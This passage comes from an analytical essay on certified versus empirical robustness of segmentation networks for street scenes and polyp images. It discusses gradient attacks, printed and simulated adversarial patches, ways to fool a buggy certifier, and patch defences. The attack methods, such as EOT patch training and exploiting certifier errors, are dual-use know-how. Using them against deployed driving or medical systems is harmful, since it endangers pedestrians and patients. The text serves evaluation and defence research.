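The last two rows differ because pooling favours large objects. Suppose one image contains a bird of 1,000 pixels, of which the model finds 900, and another contains a bird of 50 pixels, of which it finds none. If there are no false positives, the pooled IoU is 900/1,050, or 86%, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 45%. Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in the attacked masks, where small birds were gone completely and a large one was mostly intact. They attribute this to the model having learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

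The pet experiment measured only pixel accuracy, so it provides little evidence about the gap for small objects. Certified figures for Cityscapes suggest that this omission could matter. At a budget of 0.1, Massena and colleagues certify a pixel accuracy of 81.80%. For the class "person", which fills few pixels, they certify an IoU of only 3.83%, compared with 47.37% on clean images. They publish no attack result for that class, so its true worst-case IoU could be close to 4% or many points higher.

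### One attack against ten

The attacks in the 2024 study differ widely in strength. On a DeepLabV3 model trained only on attacked street scenes, the mean IoU, averaged image by image, was 33.37% on clean images. PDPGD, one of the three attacks in the pet experiment, lowered it only to 32.34%, so an evaluator using PDPGD alone would have concluded that the model was almost immune. ALMAProx, a segmentation attack from the group that developed ALMA, lowered it to 30.86%. The strongest single attack lowered it to 17.15%, and all ten together lowered it to 15.86%.

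No single attack was best everywhere. Halmosi and colleagues recorded which attack did the most damage to each image. For a model trained with the SegPGD attack on Cityscapes, an attack of their own that raises the plain cross-entropy did the most damage on 67% of images. For SEA-AT-Tiny, the same attack did the most damage on 8.5% of images, and one that uses a different loss did the most on 46%. In the twelve cases they plotted, PDPGD did the most damage on less than 1% of images.

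The attack figure for the pet photographs may not be equally far off. PDPGD and ALMAProx look for the smallest perturbation that causes a given error. When their result exceeded the budget, Halmosi and colleagues shrank it to fit, which puts such attacks at a disadvantage. The norm and the networks also differ. Lai and colleagues note that orthogonal layers keep gradients from fading, so a Lipschitz network is probably less prone to obfuscated gradients than DDC-AT was. But high accuracy under PDPGD is weak evidence of robustness, so it would be worth adapting the four attacks that did best on SEA-AT-Tiny to ℓ2 and running them on the pet network.

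Evaluations have since become much broader, though not necessarily stronger. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 segmentation models on four datasets, using three PGD-style attacks in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost all the models fail completely, so the benchmark can hardly rank them at that budget. They hold up slightly better under the ℓ2 attacks, where models that score well on clean images also tend to score well under attack.

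The benchmark's reliability measure uses attacks to estimate worst-case performance, so the true worst case may be lower than the measured score. Each attack runs for only 20 steps, on the grounds that this is enough to compare models. Halmosi and colleagues used 200 to 300 steps for their strongest attacks. Twenty steps may well rank models correctly, but an estimate of certificate slack depends on the actual score. Stopping an attack too early leaves that score too high, which makes the certificate look looser than it is.

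### Keeping to one norm

When a certificate and an attack use different norms, the gap between them does not measure how loose the certificate is or how weak the attack is, because the two norm balls contain different images. Changing every value of a 1024 by 512 pixel colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 39. The ℓ2 budgets in Massena and colleagues' tables are all below 0.7, so the attack results from the 2024 study cannot be compared with their certificates.

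Some work on classifiers compares certificates and attacks that use different norms. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as narrowing the gap between ℓ2 certificates and robustness against ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends to an ℓ2 distance of (8/255) · √3072, or 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate covers that whole ball only if its radius is at least 1.74. At the higher of the two noise levels tested, the method certifies 23.4% of the images at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at a radius of 2, so the share guaranteed against the ℓ∞ attacker is between those two figures.

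The certified accuracies that Lai and colleagues report for their best CIFAR-10 network trained without synthetic images allow a comparison within ℓ2. The upper limit here is the clean accuracy, which is the result of the weakest possible attack, leaving the image unchanged.

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Largest possible certificate slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.6% | 81.6% | 11.0 points |
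| 0.28 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 24.4 points |
| 0.42 | 42.5% | 81.6% | 39.1 points |

An ℓ2 attack that succeeded on some images would lower the upper limit and shrink the last column. Even without one, the certificate at 0.14 is at most 11 points too low. The limit on the slack grows with the budget in this table too, but only because certified accuracy falls while clean accuracy stays fixed.

### Dividing the gap

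If a stronger attack narrows the gap, at least that much of the old gap was attack slack, and the same holds for better certificates and certificate slack. For the DeepLabV3 model above, PDPGD gave 32.34% and a stronger attack gave 15.86%, so an evaluator who relied on PDPGD would have had at least 16.5 points of attack slack. In the MNIST example from Maleki and colleagues, the upper bound on the share of robust images was 48%, and combining two verifiers raised the certified share from 22% to 36%. At least 14 of the original 26 points were therefore certificate slack, and the remaining 12 could be of either kind.

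Reducing attack slack mostly takes more steps, several starting points and several losses. Halmosi and Jelasity also attacked the features inside the network instead of its final scores, which was crucial for exposing the DDC-AT model's vulnerability. If the model has a Lipschitz certificate, an attack could sensibly concentrate first on the pixels with the smallest certified radii, since these may need the smallest perturbations to flip. The radii are only lower bounds, so some of these pixels may need much larger perturbations.

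Reducing certificate slack requires a better description of what the network can output. Massena and colleagues suggest receptive-field constraints, for example, and want any such addition to stay fast enough for real-time use.

A complete verifier would compute the true worst case, and so both slacks, exactly, but only on a network small enough for it to finish. To test the explanations for the widening gap directly, someone could train a small Lipschitz segmentation network on small images, compute the exact worst case at several budgets and see which slack grows faster with ε. The result might not carry over to a full DeepLabV3, whose output pixels share far more of their input, but it would be better evidence than the widening gap alone.

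### Aiming at the worst-case mask

Attacks normally try to cause as much error as possible, wherever it is easiest. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong mask. The attacker replaces the true mask in the loss with the target and lowers the loss instead of raising it:

minimise loss(f(X + δ), target mask) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

If the target is the worst-case mask from the certificate, the attack tests directly whether that mask is attainable.

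If the attack on an image succeeds, it finds a perturbed image within the budget that produces the target mask, so the certified bound for the original image is exact and its slack is zero. The attack doesn't have to match the target pixel for pixel, because reaching any mask with the same score also proves the bound exact.

An attack that falls short of the certified bound still narrows the range in which the true worst case can lie. Suppose again that the polyp with the certified false negative rate (FNR) of 0.14 covers 10,000 pixels. The network misses 100 of them on the clean image, and the worst-case mask misses 1,400. If a targeted attack with a budget of 0.25 makes the network miss 1,000, the FNR reaches 0.10. The true worst case is then between 0.10 and 0.14, so the certificate overstates it by at most 0.04.

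The attacker can also keep the target FNR fixed and increase the budget until the attack reaches it. If the attack first reaches an FNR of 0.14 at a budget of 0.40, the smallest budget that can do this much damage is at most 0.40. The certified lower bound on that budget is about 0.25, so it underestimates the required budget by a factor of at most about 1.6.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a mask is unattainable, because the attack may have missed an image that produces it. Proving that requires an argument that covers every image in the ball. In the model with two opposing pixels, the fixed sum of the margins provided that argument. For a real network, the proof would require a verifier that can handle all the pixels of the mask together.

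The targeted attack on internal features that Halmosi and Jelasity describe cannot be used to target a computed worst-case mask. It works by imitating the features of a second image whose true mask is the target, and a computed mask has no such image. An attack on the final scores needs only the mask itself, so it could be used instead. Massena and colleagues report no targeted test of this kind, so it remains open whether an attack could produce their polyp mask.

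## From the norm ball to an attacker's real means

If a targeted attack found an image within the budget that produces the polyp mask, the mask would be attainable, but an attacker would still need to get exactly that image into the network. Whether the ball contains such an image depends only on the network, but delivering it depends on the attacker's access, their equipment and the file format, which the Lipschitz calculation does not include. A perturbation is realisable if an attacker with given means can produce it. Many perturbations in the ball are not realisable, and many realisable ones lie far outside it.

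### A budget measured in grey levels

How large a change an ℓ2 budget allows depends on the scale of the inputs. Massena and colleagues define pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe no other rescaling. Many vision programs also subtract a mean colour and divide by a standard deviation, typically about 0.225 for photographs. A budget of 0.1 measured after that division would be 0.0225 on the scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who reuses a certificate should therefore check in the code which scale the budget ε refers to.

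An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1/255 of the scale. If an attacker spreads a budget of 0.1 evenly over the 3,145,728 values of a 1024 by 1024 colour image, each value changes by

255 · 0.1 / √3,145,728 ≈ 0.014 grey levels

An 8-bit file cannot store such a change, because saving the image rounds every value back to its original level. An attacker who must deliver an 8-bit file can therefore change values only by whole levels. Changing k values by one level each gives an ℓ2 norm of √k/255, which stays within 0.1 as long as k is at most 650.

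| Budget and image | Even spread, in grey levels per value | Most values that can change by one level | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, street scene of 1024 × 1024 | 0.014 | 650 | 0.02% |
| 0.17, street scene of 1024 × 1024 | 0.024 | 1,879 | 0.06% |
| 0.25, polyp image of 256 × 256 | 0.14 | 4,064 | 2.1% |

The attacker could also concentrate the change on a single pixel, where a budget of 0.1 is enough to move all three colour values by 14 levels.

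How much an attacker loses by having to use whole levels depends on the network. Suppose the most damaging perturbation would change every value by the same amount, some up and some down. A perturbation spread evenly over all the values can move the image the full 0.1 in that direction. The 650 one-level changes move it only 0.0014, about 1.4% as far, because they leave nearly all the values unchanged. If the output depends mainly on a few hundred values, the attacker loses much less.

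The certified bound holds both for an attacker who can feed fractional values straight to the network and for one limited to 8-bit image files, since the 8-bit images in the ball are a subset of the ball. The bound is at least as loose for the second attacker, and possibly much looser.

### Rounding in the camera

An attacker who alters the scene instead of the file acts before the camera rounds its readings to whole grey levels. Suppose the camera reads one value as 100.49 and stores it as 100. If the attacker adds 0.014 levels of light, the reading becomes 100.504 and the camera stores 101. The stored value has changed by a whole level, about 70 times the change in the light.

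Most values stay the same because their readings are not close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it. If the readings are spread evenly between whole levels, about 1.4% of the 3.1 million, or some 45,000, cross a threshold. The digital change then has a norm of √45,000/255, or about 0.83. The camera's rounding has increased the perturbation from 0.1 to about 0.83, so a certificate for ε = 0.1 does not cover the image that the network receives.

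The larger change does not necessarily do more damage. Whether a value crosses a threshold depends on its fractional part, which the attacker can hardly control, so most of the digital change is effectively random. Its component in the direction the attacker intended is still about 0.1, and random changes seldom do much damage. The change may well be harmless, but the proof no longer applies. Real cameras complicate this further by adding noise and by sharpening and compressing the image. To use an ℓ2 certificate against changes in the scene, one would have to choose ε for the digital image after all this processing.

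### Access to the image, or only to the scene

In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) argue that digital perturbations threaten a self-driving system only if the attacker controls the digital image. They add that someone with that much control may have more effective ways to attack the system. This is persuasive for a car, because an attacker who can alter each frame between the camera and the network could presumably replace the frame altogether. The argument is weaker for a service that accepts uploaded images, where an attacker may control only the file.

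An attacker who controls only the scene also has to cope with a moving camera. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise computed for one image does not work on images taken from other angles or in other light. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, each from a slightly different place, so the attacker would need a new perturbation for every frame. The attacker also may not know the network's parameters.

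All these restrictions make the certified figure pessimistic. But a real attacker need not stay inside the ball, and ordinary changes to a picture can be far larger than 0.675, the highest budget in Massena and colleagues' tables. The sizes below are for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

| Change to the image | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Every value one grey level brighter | 7 |
| Camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | about 7 |
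| A slight rotation that changes 1% of the values by 0.3 each | 53 |
| A patch over 2% of the image that changes each of its values by 0.3 | 75 |

A person would not notice if the whole image became one grey level brighter, yet the ℓ2 norm of this change is 70 times a budget of 0.1. Most networks probably handle it easily, but the ℓ2 certificate does not show that they do. The same certified figure can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who must submit 8-bit files and give no information about one who puts up a poster.

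### Patches on photographs and in a simulator

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker adds to part of an image, or prints and places in the scene. It changes a small area as strongly as the attacker likes and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested patches on photographs, in a simulator and on a street.

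They made their more robust patches with Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). A program pastes the patch into training photographs at varying positions and sizes, adds noise, and measures the segmentation loss on the pixels outside the patch. It then adjusts the patch's colours to raise the average loss, and repeats. Two further terms in the loss favour smooth patterns and printable colours. For comparison, they also made patches at one fixed position, without these variations.

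Nesti and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator that generates 3D driving scenes. They put each patch on a virtual billboard of 3.75 by 7.5 metres at three places in a town. The table shows how many points of mean IoU each network lost with a patch of 150 by 300 pixels, compared with a random pattern of the same size. The simulator figures are averages over the three places.

| Network | Fixed-position patch, photographs | Fixed-position patch, simulator | EOT patch, photographs | EOT patch, simulator |
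|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 1 | 18 | 4 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The fixed-position patches did the most damage on photographs and almost none in the simulator, where the camera's viewpoint varied. The EOT patches also lost at least three quarters of their effect on ICNet and BiSeNet, but very little on DDRNet. The comparison is rough because Nesti and colleagues retrained the networks on simulator images, and the billboard's size in the image varies with its distance.

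They also used the simulator's geometry to train patches as the camera would see them on the billboard. This raised the average losses to 3, 6 and 8 points. The worst case was BiSeNet at one of the three places, where mean IoU fell from 44% with a random pattern to 31% with the trained patch.

On photographs, an EOT patch of 300 by 600 pixels, or 8.6% of the image, reduced the mean IoU of the network PSPNet to 1%, compared with 67% for a random pattern. Nesti and colleagues did not run PSPNet in the simulator because they wanted networks fast enough for driving.

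In their follow-up, Rossolini and colleagues found that two patches usually do more harm than one of the same total area. At the largest size, one patch lowered ICNet's mean IoU from 75% to 43%, and two lowered it from 68% to 21%. At the smaller sizes, however, one patch did more harm to BiSeNet than two. They also tried to make pedestrians disappear by pushing the network to give each pedestrian pixel the class of its nearest surroundings. With two patches tailored to each photograph, DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians fell from 65% to 26%. An attacker at the roadside could not tailor a poster to each frame.

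### Printed patches

For the street test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera, trained an EOT patch on them and printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster. The poster changed ICNet's labels over a considerable area, but a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened with distance. The published evidence is two pictures, with no score reported.

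They conclude that segmentation networks are fairly robust to such attacks in the real world, and they question the practical relevance of the threat. One poster and one network are weak evidence for that. The test was also hard to run well. They needed a street corner with little traffic where the network worked properly, large high-resolution prints are expensive, and the weather changed during the day. They could not use their stronger, geometry-based patches outdoors. A failed attack on a street, like one on a computer, does not prove that the network is robust. An error that stays close to the poster can also still matter if a pedestrian is standing beside it.

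Other tests have had more success in simpler settings. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch trained entirely in simulation. Once printed and attached to a real blue cylinder, it made a segmentation network label the cylinder as a cube. This shows that a printed patch can work, but the scenes contained only simple shapes, so the result is little evidence about traffic. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises a patch as a manhole cover on the road surface. Its attacks on segmentation and depth estimation worked in simulated driving scenes.

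Object detectors, which report whole objects instead of labelling pixels, may be easier to fool with a printed patch than segmentation networks. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone in a moving car filmed a person with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them when the patch was printed on it. Nesti and colleagues likewise found that segmentation networks tend to be harder to fool than classifiers.

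A patch attack can also have little effect because of the restrictions on the patch. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports attacks on driving planners, which choose the car's path. On one planner, a single patch meant to work in every scene reduced performance by at most 3.3%, although digital attacks degraded it badly. The paper attributes the patch's small effect to its restrictions and warns against treating the result as evidence of general robustness.

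### Masking and voting

A certificate against patches has to cover every pattern an attacker might print. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, presented what they believed to be the first such certificate for segmentation. Their threat model lets the attacker place one rectangle of a stated size anywhere in the image and fill it with any content. It limits the area of the change but not its strength, so it includes patches far outside any useful ℓ2 ball.

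Their method, Demasked Smoothing, makes several copies of the image and hides different parts of each. One version of it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the patch.
2. Make five copies, each of which shows every fifth column and hides the others.
3. Fill in the hidden columns with an inpainting network, which guesses missing content from what is visible.
4. Segment each copy with an ordinary network.
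5. Give each pixel the label that most of the copies agree on.

The patch is no wider than a column, so it can touch at most two neighbouring columns. These are visible in different copies, so the other three copies are unchanged. If a pixel was labelled "road" in all five copies of the clean image, it keeps that label in at least three after the attack, and "road" wins the vote. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 of them. Yatsura and colleagues call this certified recovery, because the output keeps the right label despite the patch.

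The proof uses no probabilities and makes no assumptions about how well the inpainting works. Poor inpainting makes the segmentations of the copies differ, which lowers the number of certified pixels but never leads to a false certificate.

Accuracy falls sharply because each copy shows only a fifth of the image. On ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 150 classes, the vote gave a mean IoU of 25% on clean images, compared with 53% for the same network without masking. Against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, 46% of the pixels were both correct and certified.

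Accuracy depends heavily on the masking and inpainting. In an experiment on 200 of these images, Yatsura and colleagues adapted an earlier defence for classifiers, in which each copy shows only one small region. When they segmented the masked copies directly, the mean IoU was 0.4%. It rose to 9% with inpainting and to 19% with their own masks.

### Detecting a patch instead of outvoting it

Another version of the method keeps the ordinary segmentation and adds a check that hides one wide column of the image at a time. The column positions are close enough together that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch has width w and the column has width c, the column can move at most c − w + 1 pixels between positions. For a patch 100 pixels wide in an image 1,000 pixels wide, a 150-pixel column needs 18 positions, while a 100-pixel column needs 901.

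A pixel passes the check if its ordinary label matches its label in every masked and inpainted copy. If a pixel passes on the clean image, no patch can change its label without making it fail the check. This guarantee, called certified detection, is weaker because a failed check may show only that something is wrong, not the correct label.

In return, the segmentation loses no accuracy. On ADE20K, 64% of the pixels were correct and certified against a patch covering 1% of the image. But on clean images, 20% of the correctly labelled pixels failed the check, so an alert is weak evidence of an attack.

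Both versions require a limit on how much of the image the patch covers, and a fixed poster can exceed that limit as a car approaches it. A poster that fills 0.5% of the image at 20 metres fills about 2% at 10 metres. Even the smallest patch that Nesti and colleagues tested on photographs covered 2.1%. Yatsura and colleagues found that detection still worked well at 5%, while recovery got steadily worse as they increased the patch to 2%.

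The certificate also assumes a single patch. Two patches of the same size, like the pairs that Rossolini and colleagues tested, could affect four of the five copies and change the result of the vote. Defending against two patches would take nine copies, each showing a ninth of the image.

Small objects are a more basic difficulty, because a patch can cover them completely. Averaged over all classes, the recovery method certified only 13% of a class's pixels, compared with 41% for classes that fill much of the image, such as road and sky. Certification is also slow. On five graphics processors, recovery takes about two seconds per image and detection nearly four.

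Such defences are still needed after this first attempt. In 2024, *Adversarial Manhole* called for robust defences, giving certified defences against patches as an example. *CARLA GeAR*, a tool that generates simulated driving scenes with patches on billboards and trucks, lets researchers test a defence before printing a physical patch.

### When the received image may already be attacked

Published certificates describe clean test images. The researchers have the original image and the true mask, and they calculate what an attacker could do starting from that image. In deployment, the system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered.

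An ℓ2 certificate still works here because distance is symmetric. If the received image is within ε of the clean one, any pixel whose certified radius on the received image is larger than ε has the same label on both. The voting method is symmetric too, because pasting the original content back over the patch is itself a permitted change. If all five copies of the received image agree on a pixel, the clean image would get the same label there.

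The attacker can remove the certificate, though, without changing the label, just as an attack can make SegCertify leave a pixel blank. Moving the image by ε can lower a pixel's Lipschitz radius by as much as ε. A pixel with a radius of 0.15 on the clean image is safe at a budget of 0.1, but on the attacked image its radius may be only 0.05. The system then still gives the right label but can't certify it at that budget. To guarantee a certificate after the attack, the pixel needs a clean radius of more than 2ε, or 0.2 here. In the same way, a patch can turn a vote of five to none into three to two. The share of pixels certified on a clean test set can therefore be higher than the share a system can certify under attack.

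The detection check is harder to interpret on a received image, because the theorem that Yatsura and colleagues prove applies to pixels that pass the check on the clean image, and nobody can confirm in service that they would have passed. Suppose a pedestrian is so narrow that one of the hidden columns covers them entirely, and the inpainting network fills the gap with road. On the clean image the copies disagree, so the pedestrian's pixels fail the check and are not certified. An attacker might design a patch within that column that makes the network label those pixels "road" in the ordinary segmentation and in all the other copies. The pixels would then pass the check with the wrong label.

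## What a bound proves when no attack reaches it

Massena and colleagues certify that no perturbation with a budget of 0.25 can raise the false negative rate (FNR) on their polyp image above 0.14. Suppose a hospital requires the FNR on this image to stay at or below 0.20. The bound is enough to show that it does, even if no attack can produce an FNR of 0.14:

1. The certificate is sound, so no image in the ball has an FNR above 0.14.
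2. The ball contains every attack that the hospital wants to rule out.
3. The required ceiling of 0.20 is higher than 0.14.
4. Therefore none of those attacks can push the FNR above 0.20.

None of these steps requires that some image reach 0.14. If the true worst case is 0.09, the hospital's safety margin is larger than the bound guarantees. Whether an attack can reach 0.14 matters when someone wants to show that the model fails a stricter requirement. If an attack did reach 0.14, the model would fail a ceiling of 0.10.

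### Ways the argument can fail

Certification software can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three ways to make a published Lipschitz certifier approve inputs that are not robust, two using programming errors and one using floating-point arithmetic. One of the programming errors produces wrong Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights. An attacker who chooses a model's initial weights can exploit this error even if someone else then trains the model for robustness. The attacker could also post a finished model online with impressive certificates, and anyone who checked them with the same certifier would be misled. (This paper is probably the audit that Brau and colleagues cite.) The paper's remedy is a certifier that avoids floating-point arithmetic and comes with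 a machine-checked proof of its code.

If a bound greatly overstates the damage, it may still hold when L is slightly too small. But nobody knows how much slack a particular certificate has, so nobody can say which errors it would still hold despite.

The ball must also contain every image that an attacker can deliver, because the argument doesn't apply to images outside it. An image with a printed patch, for example, can lie far outside a ball of radius 0.25. The ball can safely include images that no attacker could deliver, since these only make the result more pessimistic.

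Comparing 0.14 with 0.20 is trivial for one image, but a hospital cares about future patients. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound on classifiers' accuracy under attack in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Here ℓp means the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) For images drawn from some population, the model's accuracy under any attack within the budget is at least the share of images that it labels correctly with a certificate, assuming the attack doesn't change the right answer.

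A test set is only a sample from that population, so Mangal and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. The same inequality works for an average FNR. With n independent test images, we can be 95% confident that

population average ≤ test average + √(ln 20 / (2n))

If the average certified FNR were 0.14 on 100 images, the upper limit on the population average would be 0.26, above a ceiling of 0.20. With 1,000 images, the limit would be 0.18, below the ceiling. This assumes that future patients resemble those in the test set, and even then an individual patient's FNR can be well above the average.

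### Proven, refuted or undecided

A certificate and an attack together allow three verdicts on a required ceiling, provided they use the same model, image, measure, norm and budget:

- If the certified bound is at or below the ceiling, the requirement is proven.
- If an attack exceeds the ceiling, the requirement is refuted.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

The polyp image has a certified bound of 0.14 and a clean FNR of 0.01, which counts as the result of a very weak attack.

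| Required ceiling | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Proven | The certified bound of 0.14 is lower |
| 0.10 | Undecided | It lies between 0.01 and 0.14 |
| 0.005 | Refuted | The clean image already exceeds it |

An attack that reached 0.12 would disprove the ceiling of 0.10, and a tighter certificate of 0.09 would prove it. An attack that reached only 0.08 would do neither, no matter how long it ran.

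The hospital could also ask for protection against a smaller budget. To prove the ceiling of 0.10, the certificate can allow the attacker to flip at most 9% of the polyp pixels, not 13%. Since the knapsack starts with the pixels that need the least squared budget to flip, those 9% use at most nine thirteenths of the original squared budget. The ceiling of 0.10 is therefore provable only at budgets below about 0.21, and possibly only well below that.

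How to treat an undecided case depends on who has to prove what. A hospital that demands proof should reject the model at a ceiling of 0.10, but it has no grounds to call the model vulnerable. In the MNIST example from Maleki and colleagues, 36% of the images were proven robust and at least 52% were not robust, so up to 12% were undecided. Reporting only the 36% would make the classifier look less robust than anyone had shown it to be.

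### Good uses for a pessimistic figure

Besides its use in acceptance tests, a bound can supply one step in a larger safety argument. Suppose a doctor reliably notices a polyp if the assistant highlights at least 80% of it. The certified FNR of 0.14 guarantees that the assistant highlights at least 86% under every attack in the ball, so the condition is met. The argument holds even if the bound overstates the damage, as long as missing more pixels is never safer than missing fewer. Mangal and colleagues point to recent work on camera-based control systems, in which more accurate vision models led to stronger safety proofs for the whole system.

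The bound also helps to decide which images to study further. Massena and colleagues computed the worst-case IoU of the pedestrian class for the entire Cityscapes test set in 38 seconds, or about 8 milliseconds per image. An engineer could compute the bound for every image this way, then run slow attacks or verifiers only on those whose bound does not meet the requirement. Some of these images will turn out to be robust, so failing this check does not prove that an image is vulnerable.

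A certificate can also serve as a check while the system is running. The system acts on a prediction if it has a certificate and abstains if it doesn't, which Zargarbashi and colleagues describe as the standard use. Mangal and colleagues suggest passing uncertified inputs to a person. They consider Lipschitz methods well suited to this because the constant can be computed in advance, whereas smoothing and formal solvers are too slow. The polyp network of Massena and colleagues takes about 0.05 seconds per image. An attacker can still try to make the check fail repeatedly, which would leave the doctor without the network's help.

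A run-time check on the whole image bounds how many labels in a segmentation mask an attacker may have changed, but not which ones. If a received image of 256 by 256 pixels has a certified stability of 98%, up to 1,310 of its labels may differ from those of the clean image. Those labels could be scattered along edges or make up an entire small polyp.

It also matters which pixels the check counts. In their example without a true mask, Massena and colleagues count the pixels that the network labelled as polyp. This works for checking what an attack could do to a clean image. But if an attack has already erased the polyp, there are no polyp pixels left to count. To guard against this, the system would have to calculate how many background pixels could have been labelled polyp on a nearby image.

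### Where the figure misleads

A certified FNR of 0.14 is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of how much a model will miss in service. Most images are not attacked, most accidental noise does little damage, and real attackers may be unable to make the perturbations that the ball allows. Even under the strongest possible attack within the ball, the FNR may be much lower than 0.14.

The bound is also a poor way to rank models. Suppose one model has a certified FNR of 0.14 and a true worst case of 0.13, and another has a certified FNR of 0.20 and a true worst case of 0.05. The second is more robust, but the first has the better certificate. A user who needs proof that the FNR cannot exceed 0.15 can accept only the first. The second is the better choice for a user who wants the lowest FNR under attack, but the certificates alone can't identify it.

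The worst-case mask also does not show which pixels an attacker will flip. In the six-pixel example, the mask flips B and C, but an attacker might flip D or E. An engineer who wants to know where the labels can be trusted needs the individual radii rather than the mask.

Some bounds are too weak to be of much use. Over the polyp test set, Massena and colleagues report these certified FNRs:

| Budget ε | Certified FNR | Share of polyp pixels guaranteed |
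|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.612 | 38.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.768 | 23.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 12.9% |

The paper's illustrated image, with 0.14 at a budget of 0.25, looks far better than this. The image is probably a favourable case, though the figures may not be directly comparable because it came from a smaller version of the network than the one the paper lists for this dataset. A guarantee that the network finds at least 12.9% of the polyp pixels is valid and rules out a complete miss, but few doctors would accept a model on that basis.

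Older certificates were sometimes even weaker. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) found that two existing methods gave certified errors above 90% on networks not trained for them. The task was to tell ten digits apart, so random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. One of the methods, like the Lipschitz bound for segmentation, used a single limit on how fast the scores could change anywhere in the input space.

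### What pessimism costs

The most direct consequence of a loose bound is that a good model may fail an acceptance test. In the 2018 comparison, one method certified that attacks could cause at most 30% errors on a network, while another certified at most 20% on the same network. If a buyer had required at most 25%, the model would have failed under the first method and passed under the second. At run time, a loose bound also makes a system abstain on images that are safe.

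Looking for a tighter proof afterwards can be slow. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when developers train the network to be certifiable, as Massena and colleagues do. But training with a loose certificate may make the network smoother than it needs to be and so lower both its accuracy and its true robustness.

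Mangal and colleagues are optimistic that this drawback can be reduced. They rely on a theorem that if inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, there is a classifier that labels them all correctly and for which a simple Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. They concede that this classifier may be hard to learn and requires a larger network than robustness alone would. They also report that in the few years before 2023, the best certified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 rose by more than 50%, led by Lipschitz methods.

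I would expect this theorem to help less with segmentation.

At the edge of a polyp, two nearly identical images can have different correct labels for the same pixel, so the required separation probably fails there. Even exact radii for single pixels would not determine whether one perturbation can flip several pixels at once, as the opposing two-pixel model showed.

For now the loss of accuracy is considerable, as the drop of 12.75 points in mean IoU on Cityscapes showed. Classification shows a similar pattern. For ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 35% for a network that needs a single pass and 56% for randomised smoothing with 2,000 passes. The architectures differ, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost with a fast, deterministic proof.

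Lower accuracy on clean images affects every patient, but the protection helps only those whose images are attacked. Suppose a constrained network misses 2 percentage points more polyp pixels on clean images, but 40 points fewer under attack. It finds more polyp pixels overall only if attackers alter more than about one image in twenty. The 40 points must be a difference in pixels actually missed, which the certified bounds do not provide. A hospital might still accept a worse average for a guarantee, especially if a single successful attack would be very harmful.

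Zargarbashi and colleagues also observe that most inputs are clean, and conclude that a guarantee for every input may not be worth the computation. Their proxy certificate accepts occasional false approvals in order to run faster. The system still uses 50 passes to choose each label, which limits the overall saving to about 39-fold. Under the three-way rule, an approval from the proxy alone would not count as proof for a particular image.

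### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts the same class for every input, always with probability 0.75, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong. The segmentation equivalent is a network that labels every pixel as background, which has 100% certified stability and a 100% FNR.

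They also point out that an attacked input can have its own certificate. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Mangal and colleagues that an input with a run-time certificate is not an adversarial example, because the radius differs.

Suppose a street scene is 0.10 away from the nearest image on which a pixel's label changes from road to pavement. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move the image straight across that boundary and up to 0.15 past it. A certificate with a radius just below 0.15 can then support the wrong label, as Cullen and colleagues warn. But a system that requires a radius of at least 0.25 would reject that label, because the pixel has a different label in the clean image, which lies within 0.25 of the attacked one. Mangal and colleagues assume that the system checks a radius at least as large as the attacker's budget.

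Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius, but they question whether a deployer can know that the attacker will. They note that certified radii are often too small to cover all imperceptible changes, and that an attacker may use a different norm or rotate the image.

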